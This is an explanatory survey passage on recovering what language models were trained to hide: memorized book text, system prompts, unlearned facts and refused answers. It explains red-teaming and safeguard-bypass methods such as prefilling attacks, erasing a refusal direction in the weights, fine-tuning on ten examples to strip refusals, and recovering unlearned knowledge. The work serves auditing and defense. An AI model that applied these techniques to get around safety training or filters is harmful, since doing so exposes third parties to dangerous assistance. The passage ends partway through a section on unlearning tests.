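# Recovering what language models were trained to hide: training data, system prompts, unlearned knowledge and refused answers

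## What does it mean for a model to hide an output, and what are the four cases?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Their developers, and the businesses that build products on them, want to keep some text from users: long passages of copyrighted books, the private instructions a company gives its chatbot, facts that someone asked the developer to delete, and answers that would help a person do serious harm. Often the model can still produce this text, but training or instructions have made it unlikely to. Text or an ability suppressed in this way is called a *suppressed output*. *Elicitation* is any procedure that makes a model produce a suppressed output, whether an attacker or an auditor runs it.

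### How a model comes to have something to hide

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given an input x, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of research on making models forget, use the standard notation p(y|x) for the probability that the model gives the output y in response to x. For an output of T tokens it is a product:

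p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) × p(y₂|x, y₁) × … × p(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

A model therefore reproduces a long passage exactly only if nearly every token is very likely given the ones before it. With a probability of 0.99 per token, a particular 50-token passage appears about 60% of the time. At 0.5 per token, it appears less than once in a quadrillion attempts.

A language model can draw on information from pretraining, post-training and its context window. In pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text by repeatedly adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions. The resulting base model stores general patterns of language and fact in its weights, along with some passages nearly word for word. Post-training uses examples and ratings of good replies to turn the base model into an assistant. It can add information,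 and it includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests. The context window holds the text the model is given when it answers, which doesn't change the weights. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes how an application assembles this text from the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, the user's latest message, retrieved documents and the results of software tools.

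An output y is suppressed when a developer or operator has made its probability, p(y|x), lower on ordinary inputs x than it was before the relevant training, or than it would be without the relevant instruction. Ordinary inputs are those people send when they are not trying to get around anything. The definition leaves open how likely y is on unusual inputs. A suppressed output rarely has zero probability, because the last step of a standard language model gives every token some positive probability, although the sampling software may discard the least likely ones.

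If the hidden output is a page of a novel, y is one particular string. But a dangerous question has many useful answers, in different wordings and languages, so the relevant quantity is the sum of p(y|x) over all of them. Lowering the probability of one wording may barely reduce that sum.

### Suppression and removal

A developer who wants to stop a model from producing an output can try to make the output unlikely or try to remove its source. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, call these suppression and removal, and argue that confusing them has misled both researchers and policymakers. Developers can't look up a record in a model's weights and erase it, as they would in a database, so removal in the strict sense means deleting the data from the training set and training a new model from scratch. Researchers call this the "gold standard",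 but it is often too expensive. Suppression leaves the source in place. The developer either trains the model further to steer it away from the content, or leaves the model unchanged and adds a filter that blocks offending replies before the user sees them.

Ren and colleagues formalize the retraining standard. Let p* be the output distribution of a model retrained without the *forget set* (the data that the model should forget), and pᵤ that of the original model after an unlearning procedure. The aim is to minimize some distance D(pᵤ, p*). Because this distance compares only outputs, the unlearned model could match the retrained one on every input that anyone has tried and still carry the data in its weights.

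A model retrained without a piece of information may still produce it. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a phone number, which a retrained model could produce by generalizing from the many other phone numbers it has seen. A retrained model might also infer an answer from other things it knows or from hints in the prompt. The premise of *REBEL* (2026), a method for testing unlearned models, is therefore too strict if taken literally. It holds that after true removal no prompt should reliably elicit the hidden answer. A leak is good evidence that knowledge survived unlearning only if the retrained model would not have leaked it too.

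Removing information involves different steps in each case. An operator can leave a password out of a chatbot's context, and a developer can drop a book from the next training run. But Bogen and colleagues point out that removal works on discrete pieces of data, while "how to synthesize a toxic molecule" is a pattern a model may learn from many documents, most of them harmless on their own.

### The attacker's three levers

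Suppression covers ordinary inputs to one fixed model, and an attacker can depart from those conditions in three ways.

One way to recover a hidden output is to try other inputs. The developer lowered p(y|x) for the questions it anticipated, so the attacker looks for an x′ on which p(y|x′) is still high. An input that makes a model answer a request it was trained to refuse is a *jailbreak*. No defender can check every x′, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10¹⁰⁰ different strings of just 20 tokens. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) note that such strings far outnumber the particles in the known universe. They conclude that the worst behaviour found by searching over inputs is only a lower bound on the worst behaviour the model can produce.

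Another way to recover a hidden output is to draw more samples. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For q of one in a thousand, that is 63% after 1,000 attempts and over 99% after 5,000, even though a model that refuses 99.9% of the time looks safe to someone who asks once. In practice, attackers combine both methods by sending many slightly altered versions of the same request. Someone must still pick the one success out of thousands of failures, and how easy that is depends heavily on the secret.

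The last option is to change the model, which Che and colleagues call *tampering*. The attacker fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further on chosen examples) or alters its internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text). The input may then be an ordinary question, because p itself has changed.

### The four cases

A student gives an assistant the first sentence of a recent novel and asks for the rest of the page, word for word. The model has memorized the page if the text is in its weights. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes this from *extraction*, in which the model reproduces the text. A model won't reproduce everything it has memorized. The attacker checks for extraction by comparing the reply with the book. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting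 books from production language models*, describe the usual research test, which gives a model the first 50 tokens of a known 100-token training passage and counts a success if it writes the other 50 exactly. Fifty tokens is about 37 words. Cooper warns that a shorter match may be a stock phrase or something the prompt gave away, and that a chatbot that repeats a sentence on request hasn't shown that it memorized it.

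An online shop gives its customer-service bot a page of instructions on how to greet people, when to offer a refund and which tools to use. The shop places these instructions, called the *system prompt*, in the context before the customer's first message. A customer asks to see them, and the bot declines. Formally, the input is x = (s, u), where s is the system prompt and u is the customer's message. The attacker controls only u and tries to make the output y equal s. *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (2026) lists access credentials, internal policies and proprietary workflows among the possible contents of s. Even a prompt with no such secrets can be useful to an attacker. *Just Ask* (2026) describes extraction as reconnaissance for later attacks, since the prompt may reveal what the model refuses, with what exceptions, and which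 tools it can reach.

Here the attacker has no original to check against, and a model can generate a plausible but false set of instructions. *Just Ask* instead checks whether repeated extractions agree. This is sensible, but a model that generates the same false instructions every time would pass this check.

In the third case, a woman finds that an assistant knows her phone number and asks the developer to delete it. European data-protection law gives people a right to erasure, although Bogen and colleagues note that lawyers still debate how it applies to trained models. The developer applies *unlearning*, a change to the trained model meant to undo the effect of the forget set, and the assistant then answers that it does not know the number. Developers may use the same techniques on hazardous knowledge, which could be used to harm the public. A tester who wrote down the number beforehand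 can tell immediately if the assistant gives it again, but an outsider who never knew it must check some other way, such as by calling it.

The last case is a refused answer, as when someone asks an assistant how to get into a neighbour's locked car. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public rulebook for its models' conduct, requires them to follow users' and developers' instructions except in categories that call for a refusal or a "safe completion". The knowledge behind a refused answer may come from many sources, so there may be no single text to compare a recovered answer with, and success becomes a matter of judgement. Che and colleagues use an automated grader to score how far the model complied, but a fluent and willing answer can still be wrong, and an attacker without expertise may not notice.

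| Case | Where the secret sits | What hides it | Who bears the harm | How an attacker recognizes success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized book page | In the weights, from pretraining | Training against recitation; output filters | Authors and publishers; for private text, the people it describes | A near-exact match with the true text, at least 50 tokens long |
| System prompt | In the context window | Instructions and training not to disclose it; filters | The operator, and anyone its credentials or policies protect | Agreement among repeated extractions; a credential that works |
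| Unlearned fact | In the weights, if unlearning left it there | The unlearning procedure | The person concerned; for hazardous knowledge, the public | A match with the known answer, or an outside check |
| Refused request | In the weights, often with no single source | Refusal training; input and output filters | Third parties, sometimes the user | An expert's or a grader's judgement; trying the answer out |

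### Levels of access

The levers an attacker can use depend on their access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definitions. With *black-box access*, a person can send inputs and read the replies, as any customer can, so only the first two levers are available. *White-box access* covers the whole system, including its weights, its activations, and its gradients, which show how a small change to any number inside the model would alter the output. The attacker can then tamper with the model freely, and can also use gradients to search for effective inputs instead of guessing. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer publishes the weights, has white-box access.

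Fine-tuning access lies between the two. Some developers let customers upload examples and train a private copy of the model but keep the weights on their own servers, so customers can change the weights without seeing them. Casper and colleagues grouped fine-tuning with white-box access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count fine-tuning on one's own data as *grey-box access*, an intermediate level that also includes seeing output token probabilities. The later classification fits the commercial service better, since a paying customer may be able to fine-tune a model without having anything like full access.

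More access to the model helps an attacker in only some of these cases. White-box access exposes whatever book pages and hazardous facts the weights still hold, but it does not reveal the shop's system prompt, which was never in the weights. An attacker who downloads the same model the shop uses still won't have the prompt. Nayan and colleagues therefore assume a remote customer with black-box access, while research on unlearning has to account for tampering.

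### Auditors do the same things

The people who try hardest to elicit suppressed outputs are often working on safety. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* explains that without such work, evaluators may underestimate what a model can do and what a skilled or malicious user could get out of it. The institute uses "elicitation" more broadly, to include giving a model better tools or more attempts at problems that nobody trained it to avoid. Auditors and attackers use many of the same techniques, but auditors have permission and usually more information or access. They may already know what the model was trained to hide, and they may receive a "helpful-only" version that was not trained to refuse.

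In the European Union, some companies have formally committed to this. Signatories of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) (GPAI is general-purpose AI) agree to match the elicitation abilities of the relevant misusers. They also agree to test safeguards against attacks such as jailbreaking or fine-tuning when their risk assessment depends on those safeguards. The European Commission says this part of the code is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

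The four cases have methods in common, and developers' rules already group some of the cases together. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* lists rules on information hazards, creators' rights and people's privacy together. Nayan and colleagues write that jailbreak techniques can help to extract a system prompt, but that success at one objective does not establish success at another. Evidence is needed to show whether the cases share a cause and how far a remedy for one works for the others. If a defense stops a model from reciting novels, does it also protect a system prompt or keep a refusal in place? Does a formal guarantee for training records, such as differential privacy, which limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, also apply to a secret in the context or an answer that can be worded in many ways? Could one evaluation cover all four cases, when success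 means an exact match in one and depends on an expert's opinion in another?

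## How does refusal training hide an answer, and why can the answer be recovered?

When an assistant declines to explain how to get into a neighbour's locked car, the refusal comes from post-training, which makes better replies more likely than worse ones. Post-training can do this without removing what the model learned about locks in pretraining.

### Refusal training, step by step

In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the assistant to get high scores from that second model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to pursue the same objective without the second model. Their method, DPO, is simple enough to follow by hand.

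DPO starts from a model that can already follow instructions. The developer keeps a frozen copy of this starting model, whose probabilities are written p₀ below, and trains another copy, p, on sets of three texts: a prompt x, a winning reply y_w and a losing reply y_l. For refusal training, x might be the question about the car, y_w a polite refusal and y_l a set of instructions. The data also needs harmless questions on which the helpful answer wins, or the model would learn to refuse everything. For each example, training reduces this loss:

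L = −log σ( β log [p(y_w|x) / p₀(y_w|x)] − β log [p(y_l|x) / p₀(y_l|x)] )

Each ratio is a reply's probability now divided by its probability before training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model near its starting point. The loss is small when training has raised the refusal's probability by a much larger factor than the answer's.

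At first, both ratios equal 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Each update makes the refusal more likely and the instructions less likely. Rafailov and colleagues show that the size of the update depends on how wrongly the model ranks the two replies. When the refusal is far enough ahead, the updates shrink towards zero, so training almost stops suppressing the answer once it is unlikely, regardless of what the weights still contain.

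The ideal end point of this training has a formula too. If r(x, y) is the reward that the human choices imply, the trained model should satisfy

p(y|x) = p₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Training therefore reweights what the starting model would have written. Suppose the starting model answers the car question 90% of the time and refuses 10% of the time, the refusal's reward is higher by 1, and β is 0.1. The odds shift by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the answer now appears roughly once in 2,400 attempts. No finite reward brings it to zero.

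The loss also depends only on the probability of each whole reply, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If training lowers the probability of a harmful answer's first token from 0.9 to 0.0001 and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole answer becomes 9,000 times less likely. But if that first token appears anyway, the rest of the answer is as likely as it was before training.

### The first few tokens

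Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that real models come close to this extreme. Using 330 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, they measured how far the predictions of two chat models (from the Llama-2 and Gemma families) differed from those of their base models at each token. The difference was greatest over the first few tokens and much smaller after that. On the same requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96% of the time.

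The opening words of a reply strongly affected whether the model complied. The Llama-2 base model, which has no refusal training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests, but only 2.1% when the researchers started its reply with an apology and a refusal. In a prefilling attack, the attacker supplies the beginning of the model's reply, as some commercial interfaces have allowed. The chat model complied with none of the requests when asked directly, but with 42% when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer and 57% when given the first 40.

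Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People who write example replies don't naturally start a harmful answer and then refuse partway through. In reinforcement learning the model trains on its own replies, and once these nearly always open with a refusal, it seldom writes a harmful passage that the developer could penalize. Their account also explains why some attackers search only for an input that makes an agreeable opening likely, and why repeated sampling sometimes gets past a refusal.

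Later work has shown that a refusal at the start does not always determine the rest of the reply. Tian et al. (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, fine-tuned a coding model on harmful cybersecurity data and tested it on 110 requests. For 68 of them, the model still showed a fairly strong initial preference for refusing, but it went on to produce harmful content in 52 of those cases. A test that checks only for an opening apology would have counted many of these replies as safe.

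### A direction in the activations

Another explanation concerns the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The activations at any point in the text can be treated as a position in a space of thousands of dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) averaged the positions for 128 harmful instructions and for a set of harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the space, and they found one that controlled refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters.

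Erasing the component along this direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones, and one model declined to list the benefits of yoga because, it said, yoga could be dangerous. The erasure can be made permanent by editing the weights, with no further training and no examples of harmful answers. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, this edit succeeded 79% of the time against Qwen 7B. Against Llama-2 7B, it succeeded 23% of the time with the model's default system prompt and 80% without it. The system prompt therefore also affected refusal, but anyone who has the weights can leave it out.

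Later work showed that the single direction is a simplification. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of requests beyond the model's abilities and of questions too vague to answer. Many of the directions differed substantially, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. Yet adding any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way, and the choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal. Erasing the safety direction removed safety refusals, so the 2024 result still holds for an attacker who only wants dangerous answers, but it left roughly 30–50% of the other refusals in place.

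Recognizing harm and refusing also seem to be partly separate processes. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes 2025 experiments by Zhao and colleagues in which jailbroken models still represented a request as harmful while they answered it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the internal signal of harm grows clearer as a harmful answer gets longer. To read it, the researchers insert the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn and examine the activations there. The link from recognizing harm to the model's output is therefore shallow, and a defender might be able to use the signal that remains.

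### Ten examples

If refusal rests on a small change to the model, a little further training should undo it. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, using Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through the company's own fine-tuning service. They trained each model on ten harmful questions with harmful answers, then tested it on 330 different requests in 11 categories. The share of replies with the highest harmfulness rating rose from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50% for Llama-2. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20.

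Ten examples cannot teach a model the answers to hundreds of unrelated questions, so most of what came out must already have been in the weights. This is some of the most direct evidence that refusal training suppresses answers rather than removing them. The examples didn't need to be harmful. Ten innocuous ones that trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to be absolutely obedient raised the rate to 87.3%, and none of the moderation tools the researchers tried flagged them. Even training on an ordinary instruction-following dataset raised the rate from 5.5% to 31.8%.

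Both models are now old, but the weakness persists in newer open ones. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ten harmful examples still raised attack success above 70% on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine kinds of tampering against 21 open-weight models, tuning each attack to each model. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, since a model that complies but has lost its abilities is of little use. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the most effective attack on each model scored above 0.74. Larger models were also vulnerable in preliminary tests, where models with 32 and 70 billion parameters scored 0.88 and 0.93.

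### What a refusing model still knows

Fine-tuning changes the model, so it may rebuild an ability instead of uncovering one. Two studies looked for the knowledge without changing the weights.

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on WMDP, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for hazardous biological, chemical and cyber knowledge. Each model received each question several times in open form, then again with four options and an instruction to reply with a letter. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice version, even for questions they usually refused in open form. They chose the correct letter about as often on questions they tended to refuse in open form as on questions they never refused.

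The activations suggest why the multiple-choice form avoids refusals. In Llama, open questions that the model usually refused had a similarity of about 0.11 to the refusal direction, compared with 0.035 for the same questions in multiple-choice form and 0.03 for harmless text. The instruction to give a letter caused the difference. When the researchers disabled the parts of the network that select the letter, the probability of a refusal rose modestly, from under 1% to about 5%, and the effect was weaker in Qwen. Choosing the right letter is much easier than writing out a working procedure, so correct choices show that the model has relevant knowledge but are weaker evidence that its full answer would be useful.

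In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (2025, revised 2026), Zahraei, Tur and colleagues studied opinions instead of hazards. They asked 26 models how people in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa answer survey questions, 29 of which covered topics that safety training often targets, such as homosexuality and domestic violence. When a model refused, they took its probabilities for the first token of the reply, kept only those for the permitted answers (such as 1 to 4) and computed the average answer they implied. They scored this against the survey average, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for the greatest possible error. If the survey average is 2.8 on a four-point scale and the model's is 2.2, the score is 0.8.

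On the sensitive questions, the hidden distributions behind refusals scored 0.718, compared with 0.690 for the answers models gave freely. The hidden distributions were more accurate in 19 of the 23 models with alignment training. Zahraei and colleagues call this the *alignment veto*, meaning that the model has formed an answer but safety training blocks it.

The gap is small and comes from comparing different questions. Models may refuse most on topics where public opinion is lopsided and therefore easy to predict. The average gap also disappeared when the researchers widened the set to 222 questions, and they warn against relying on the measure for any single question. On nine of the 29 sensitive questions, models answered readily but wrongly, so refusals were not hiding accurate answers there.

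Their other experiments are stronger evidence of suppression. One 32-billion-parameter model's refusal rate on the sensitive questions rose from 9% to 36% over three successive stages of post-training, while the accuracy of the answers it did give rose slightly. Strengthening or erasing a refusal direction moved the refusal rate anywhere between 0% and 100%, and when the direction was erased, the model wrote the answer its internal probabilities had favoured.

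### Training that raises the cost

Refusals need not be easy to bypass. To repair the weakness they diagnosed in 2024, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which a harmful answer begins and then breaks off into a refusal. This taught the model to refuse even after it had begun a harmful answer. They mixed in ordinary requests to preserve its usefulness, and its win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

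| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Computer-optimized text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The new examples helped most against the attack they imitated. The success rate of optimized text, which can be tuned to exploit other weaknesses, only halved.

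DPO can suppress unsafe replies further into an answer when the training pairs are presented in stages. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that this method produces about three times as much total suppression as standard DPO. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of ordinary training has usually faded, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's measure.

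Another approach weakens the mechanism that produces harmful answers. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) pruned models by setting selected weights to zero, then fine-tuned them on harmless data. Compared with unpruned models given the same fine-tuning, harmfulness scores were 88% lower for an 8-billion-parameter Llama but only 32% lower for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen. Pruning comes closer than refusal training to removing the ability to give harmful answers, though this test did not include an attacker trying to restore it.

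Determined tampering remains much harder to withstand. A company that runs its own fine-tuning service can limit how much customers' training changes the first few tokens of the model's answers. Qi and colleagues used this limit to cut the success rate of a 100-example attack on Llama-2 from 88.9% to 4.6%, but someone who has downloaded the weights can ignore it. Hossain and colleagues found that one defense based on adversarial training, where the developer simulates attacks during training, lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but the model's general knowledge score fell from about 0.45 to 0.18. Another defense cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model when the attacker was limited to 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. At full strength, the attack produced harmfulness scores of at least 0.82 against every version of the two defenses they retested.

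### How hard current models are to jailbreak

Developers of commercial models no longer rely on refusal training alone. They add classifiers, separate models that screen requests and replies, so a jailbreak has to get past both the refusal training and the classifiers. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with such classifiers in June 2026. According to HEAL Security, it has the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5 and passes flagged requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also describes one model in two configurations, with extra safeguards on the public one in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The underlying model can still answer the blocked requests, since Anthropic offers it to other customers without the extra safeguards.

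In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that its testers had got past the safeguards of every system they examined using universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. But the effort required had risen steeply. For requests about biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to break one leading system and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to break another released six months later.

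Progress has been uneven. AISI often found it much easier to get answers on other subjects than on biological misuse, which is among the best defended. Some recent systems could be broken with basic, widely known jailbreaks, and open-weight models were especially hard to protect. More capable models were not reliably more resistant, and AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much work each company puts into its defenses. Companies also match safeguards to the danger they think a model poses. In June 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5 safeguards similar to those of its earlier models, reasoning that it was far weaker than Mythos 5 at cyber tasks.

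Tests of the 2026 models support the same conclusion. AIS's *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used automated attacks to try to get the models to answer 7,826 harmful requests, and had three other models judge each apparent success. Both Claude models resisted most attacks. Fixed disguises, such as encoding a request, hardly ever worked. Most successes came from adaptive attacks, which revise each attempt based on the model's last reply.

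HEAL Security also reports Anthropic's statement that outside testers spent over 1,000 hours on Fable 5 before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Within days of the release, a well-known jailbreaker announced a bypass. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. The two sides had no agreed definition of a jailbreak, and Anthropic later published a draft scale for rating how serious one is.

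Attackers are also automating their work. In February 2026 AISI announced a technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems without an expert devising each one, so hours of expert labour may become a less useful measure of security. AISI still considers it worthwhile to make jailbreaks harder to find. It expects dangerous abilities to become cheaper to build into less protected models, and argues that strong safeguards on the leading models give governments and defenders time to prepare.

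## Does unlearning delete knowledge or only make it harder to reach?

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights, and unlearning is supposed to remove it. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety wrote on its web page for *The WMDP Benchmark* that unlearning methods "remove hazardous knowledge from the model altogether". Later tests have mostly contradicted this. Attackers who fine-tune an unlearned model, compress it or read its activations have recovered much of the supposedly removed knowledge, although a few methods from 2026 have resisted attack better.

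### What full unlearning would require

Let A be a training procedure, D the full training data, F the forget set and U an unlearning procedure. Training involves chance, such as random starting weights, so A(D) is a distribution over possible models, not one model. *Exact unlearning*, as *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) defines it, means that

U(A(D), F) has the same distribution as A(D without F).

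If unlearning were perfect, no test could distinguish the unlearned model from one retrained without the data better than chance. For neural networks, the only known way to achieve this is to retrain at least part of the model from scratch, according to *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), a report on a research competition.

*Approximate unlearning* requires only that the two distributions be close. *Position* (2026) notes that researchers may measure the distance between the models' weights or their behaviour on chosen prompts. One formal version uses the measure of closeness from differential privacy, but most researchers test closeness by experiment instead of proving it.

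A model retrained without the forget set may still answer some questions about it correctly, so neither definition requires the unlearned model to fail them all. By the standard in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026), the unlearned model should answer the same questions correctly as the retrained one, and *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) treats the retrained model's accuracy as the goal. Suppose a retrained model would score 40% on a set of four-option questions. An unlearned model that scores 25%, the rate expected from guessing, has lost too much. One that scores 5% must still hold information about the right answers, since it picks them less often than it would by guessing.

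### Lowering the probability of an answer

The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, reverses training by adjusting the weights to make the text to be forgotten less likely. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that the model soon writes gibberish, because the updates stay about as strong after that text has become improbable and the weights keep changing.

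Their alternative, NPO, adapts the DPO method used in refusal training. It treats each forget-set answer as a losing reply and supplies no winning one. If p₀ is the model before unlearning and p the model now, the loss for an answer y to a prompt x is

L = (2/β) log(1 + [p(y|x) / p₀(y|x)]^β).

Each NPO update equals the gradient-ascent update multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β), where r is the ratio p/p₀. Both r and the multiplier start at 1. The multiplier shrinks as the answer becomes less likely, so NPO's updates become smaller than those gradient ascent would make. With β at 0.1, the multiplier falls to 0.18 once the answer is 10¹⁰ times less likely than at the start, and to 0.02 once it is 10²⁰ times less likely.

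Cutting each token's probability by 37% makes a 50-token passage ten billion times less likely. If the original model gave every token a probability of 0.99, each would still have about 0.62, so the correct token would remain the likeliest at every step. The loss also measures only how far the model has moved from the original, which knew the answer, and not how close it is to a model retrained without the data.

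Zhang and colleagues compared their results with retrained models. They used TOFU, a set of biographies of 200 fictitious authors, because researchers can train a model with or without particular authors using little compute. NPO, combined with a term that preserves performance on the *retain set* (the data the model should keep), gave reasonable results even when the model had to forget half of the authors, while earlier methods struggled to forget a tenth.

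### Scrambling the activations

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, alters what the model computes when it reads hazardous text. The developer picks a layer of the network and a random direction u, which stays fixed throughout. Let h(t) be the layer's activations at token t and h₀(t) the original model's activations there. Training minimizes the sum of two terms, in the form that *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) gives:

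L = average over hazardous text of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² + α × average over harmless text of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖².

The first term pushes the activations on hazardous text towards a single meaningless vector, with c setting its size. The second term keeps the activations on harmless text where they were, and α sets the balance between the two terms. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* describes the aim as scrambling the activations on hazardous data while leaving the rest unchanged. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) showed that steering the activations this way lowers the model's confidence in its next token, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers.

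*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* describes RMU as highly sensitive to keywords. Once a hazardous concept appears in a prompt, RMU's distortion affects every later token. This suggests that the model detects a dangerous topic and then disrupts its own processing, unlike a model that never learned the topic.

An early version of the method, CUT, produced the results behind the Center for AI Safety's claim. In *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), CUT lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open model, on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Simple classifiers trained on the model's activations could not find the answers either. But CUT changed the weights in only three layers, so anything stored in the other layers was still there.

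### Why a low score is weak evidence

A score of 29.3% shows that the model no longer answers those questions when asked that way. To establish that it is equivalent to a retrained model, the researchers would also need that model's score.

Whether a model seems to have forgotten something also depends on the form of the question. Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, tested models that had supposedly forgotten particular people. After one method, a model answered that the Italian historian Benedetto Varchi was born in New York City. A test that looks for the true answer in the reply would count this as forgetting, but Sun and colleagues found that yes-no and multiple-choice questions often exposed knowledge that such methods had covered with false information.

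Their own method trains the model to spread its probability evenly over the options of multiple-choice questions. After this training, the model refused over 90% of open questions about the people it was trained to forget. They take this as a sign that the knowledge was removed, but models that refuse dangerous requests still have the relevant knowledge, and the even spread over the options is what the method trained for.

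Jailbreak tests can also miss surviving knowledge. Dang and colleagues found that RMU models resisted adversarial jailbreaks, but in other work human testers recovered supposedly unlearned knowledge from RMU models with hand-written attacks.

### The held-out-facts test

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a test that needs no retrained model. They start with a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the fact, the weights would look the same, apart from chance, whichever year had been correct. Formally, with θ for the trained weights and Y for the answer,

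I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this directly for billions of weights, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They choose facts that the model has learned and that can't be inferred from one another, and apply unlearning to all of them. An attacker then fine-tunes the unlearned model on some of the facts, T, and the researchers measure the model's accuracy on the rest, V, which the attacker never sees.

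The attacker fine-tunes the model on T and tests it only on V, which the model never sees in training. If the attacker trained and tested on the same forgotten facts, a high score could mean that the model had kept them or that it had just learned them again. Because T gives no help in guessing V, training on T can only weaken whatever was suppressing the whole group of facts. Accuracy well above chance on V therefore has to come from information still in the weights. A model that had lost the facts would score near chance.

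The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three sets of facts it had learned in pretraining: the years of 20th-century events, questions from a general knowledge test, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Each set had five parts of 157 questions, four for T and one for V. Deeb and Roger tested RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on wrong answers. They set each method's strength so that accuracy on retained material fell by no more than 5%. Unlearning used plain sentences, while the attack and the final test used multiple-choice questions.

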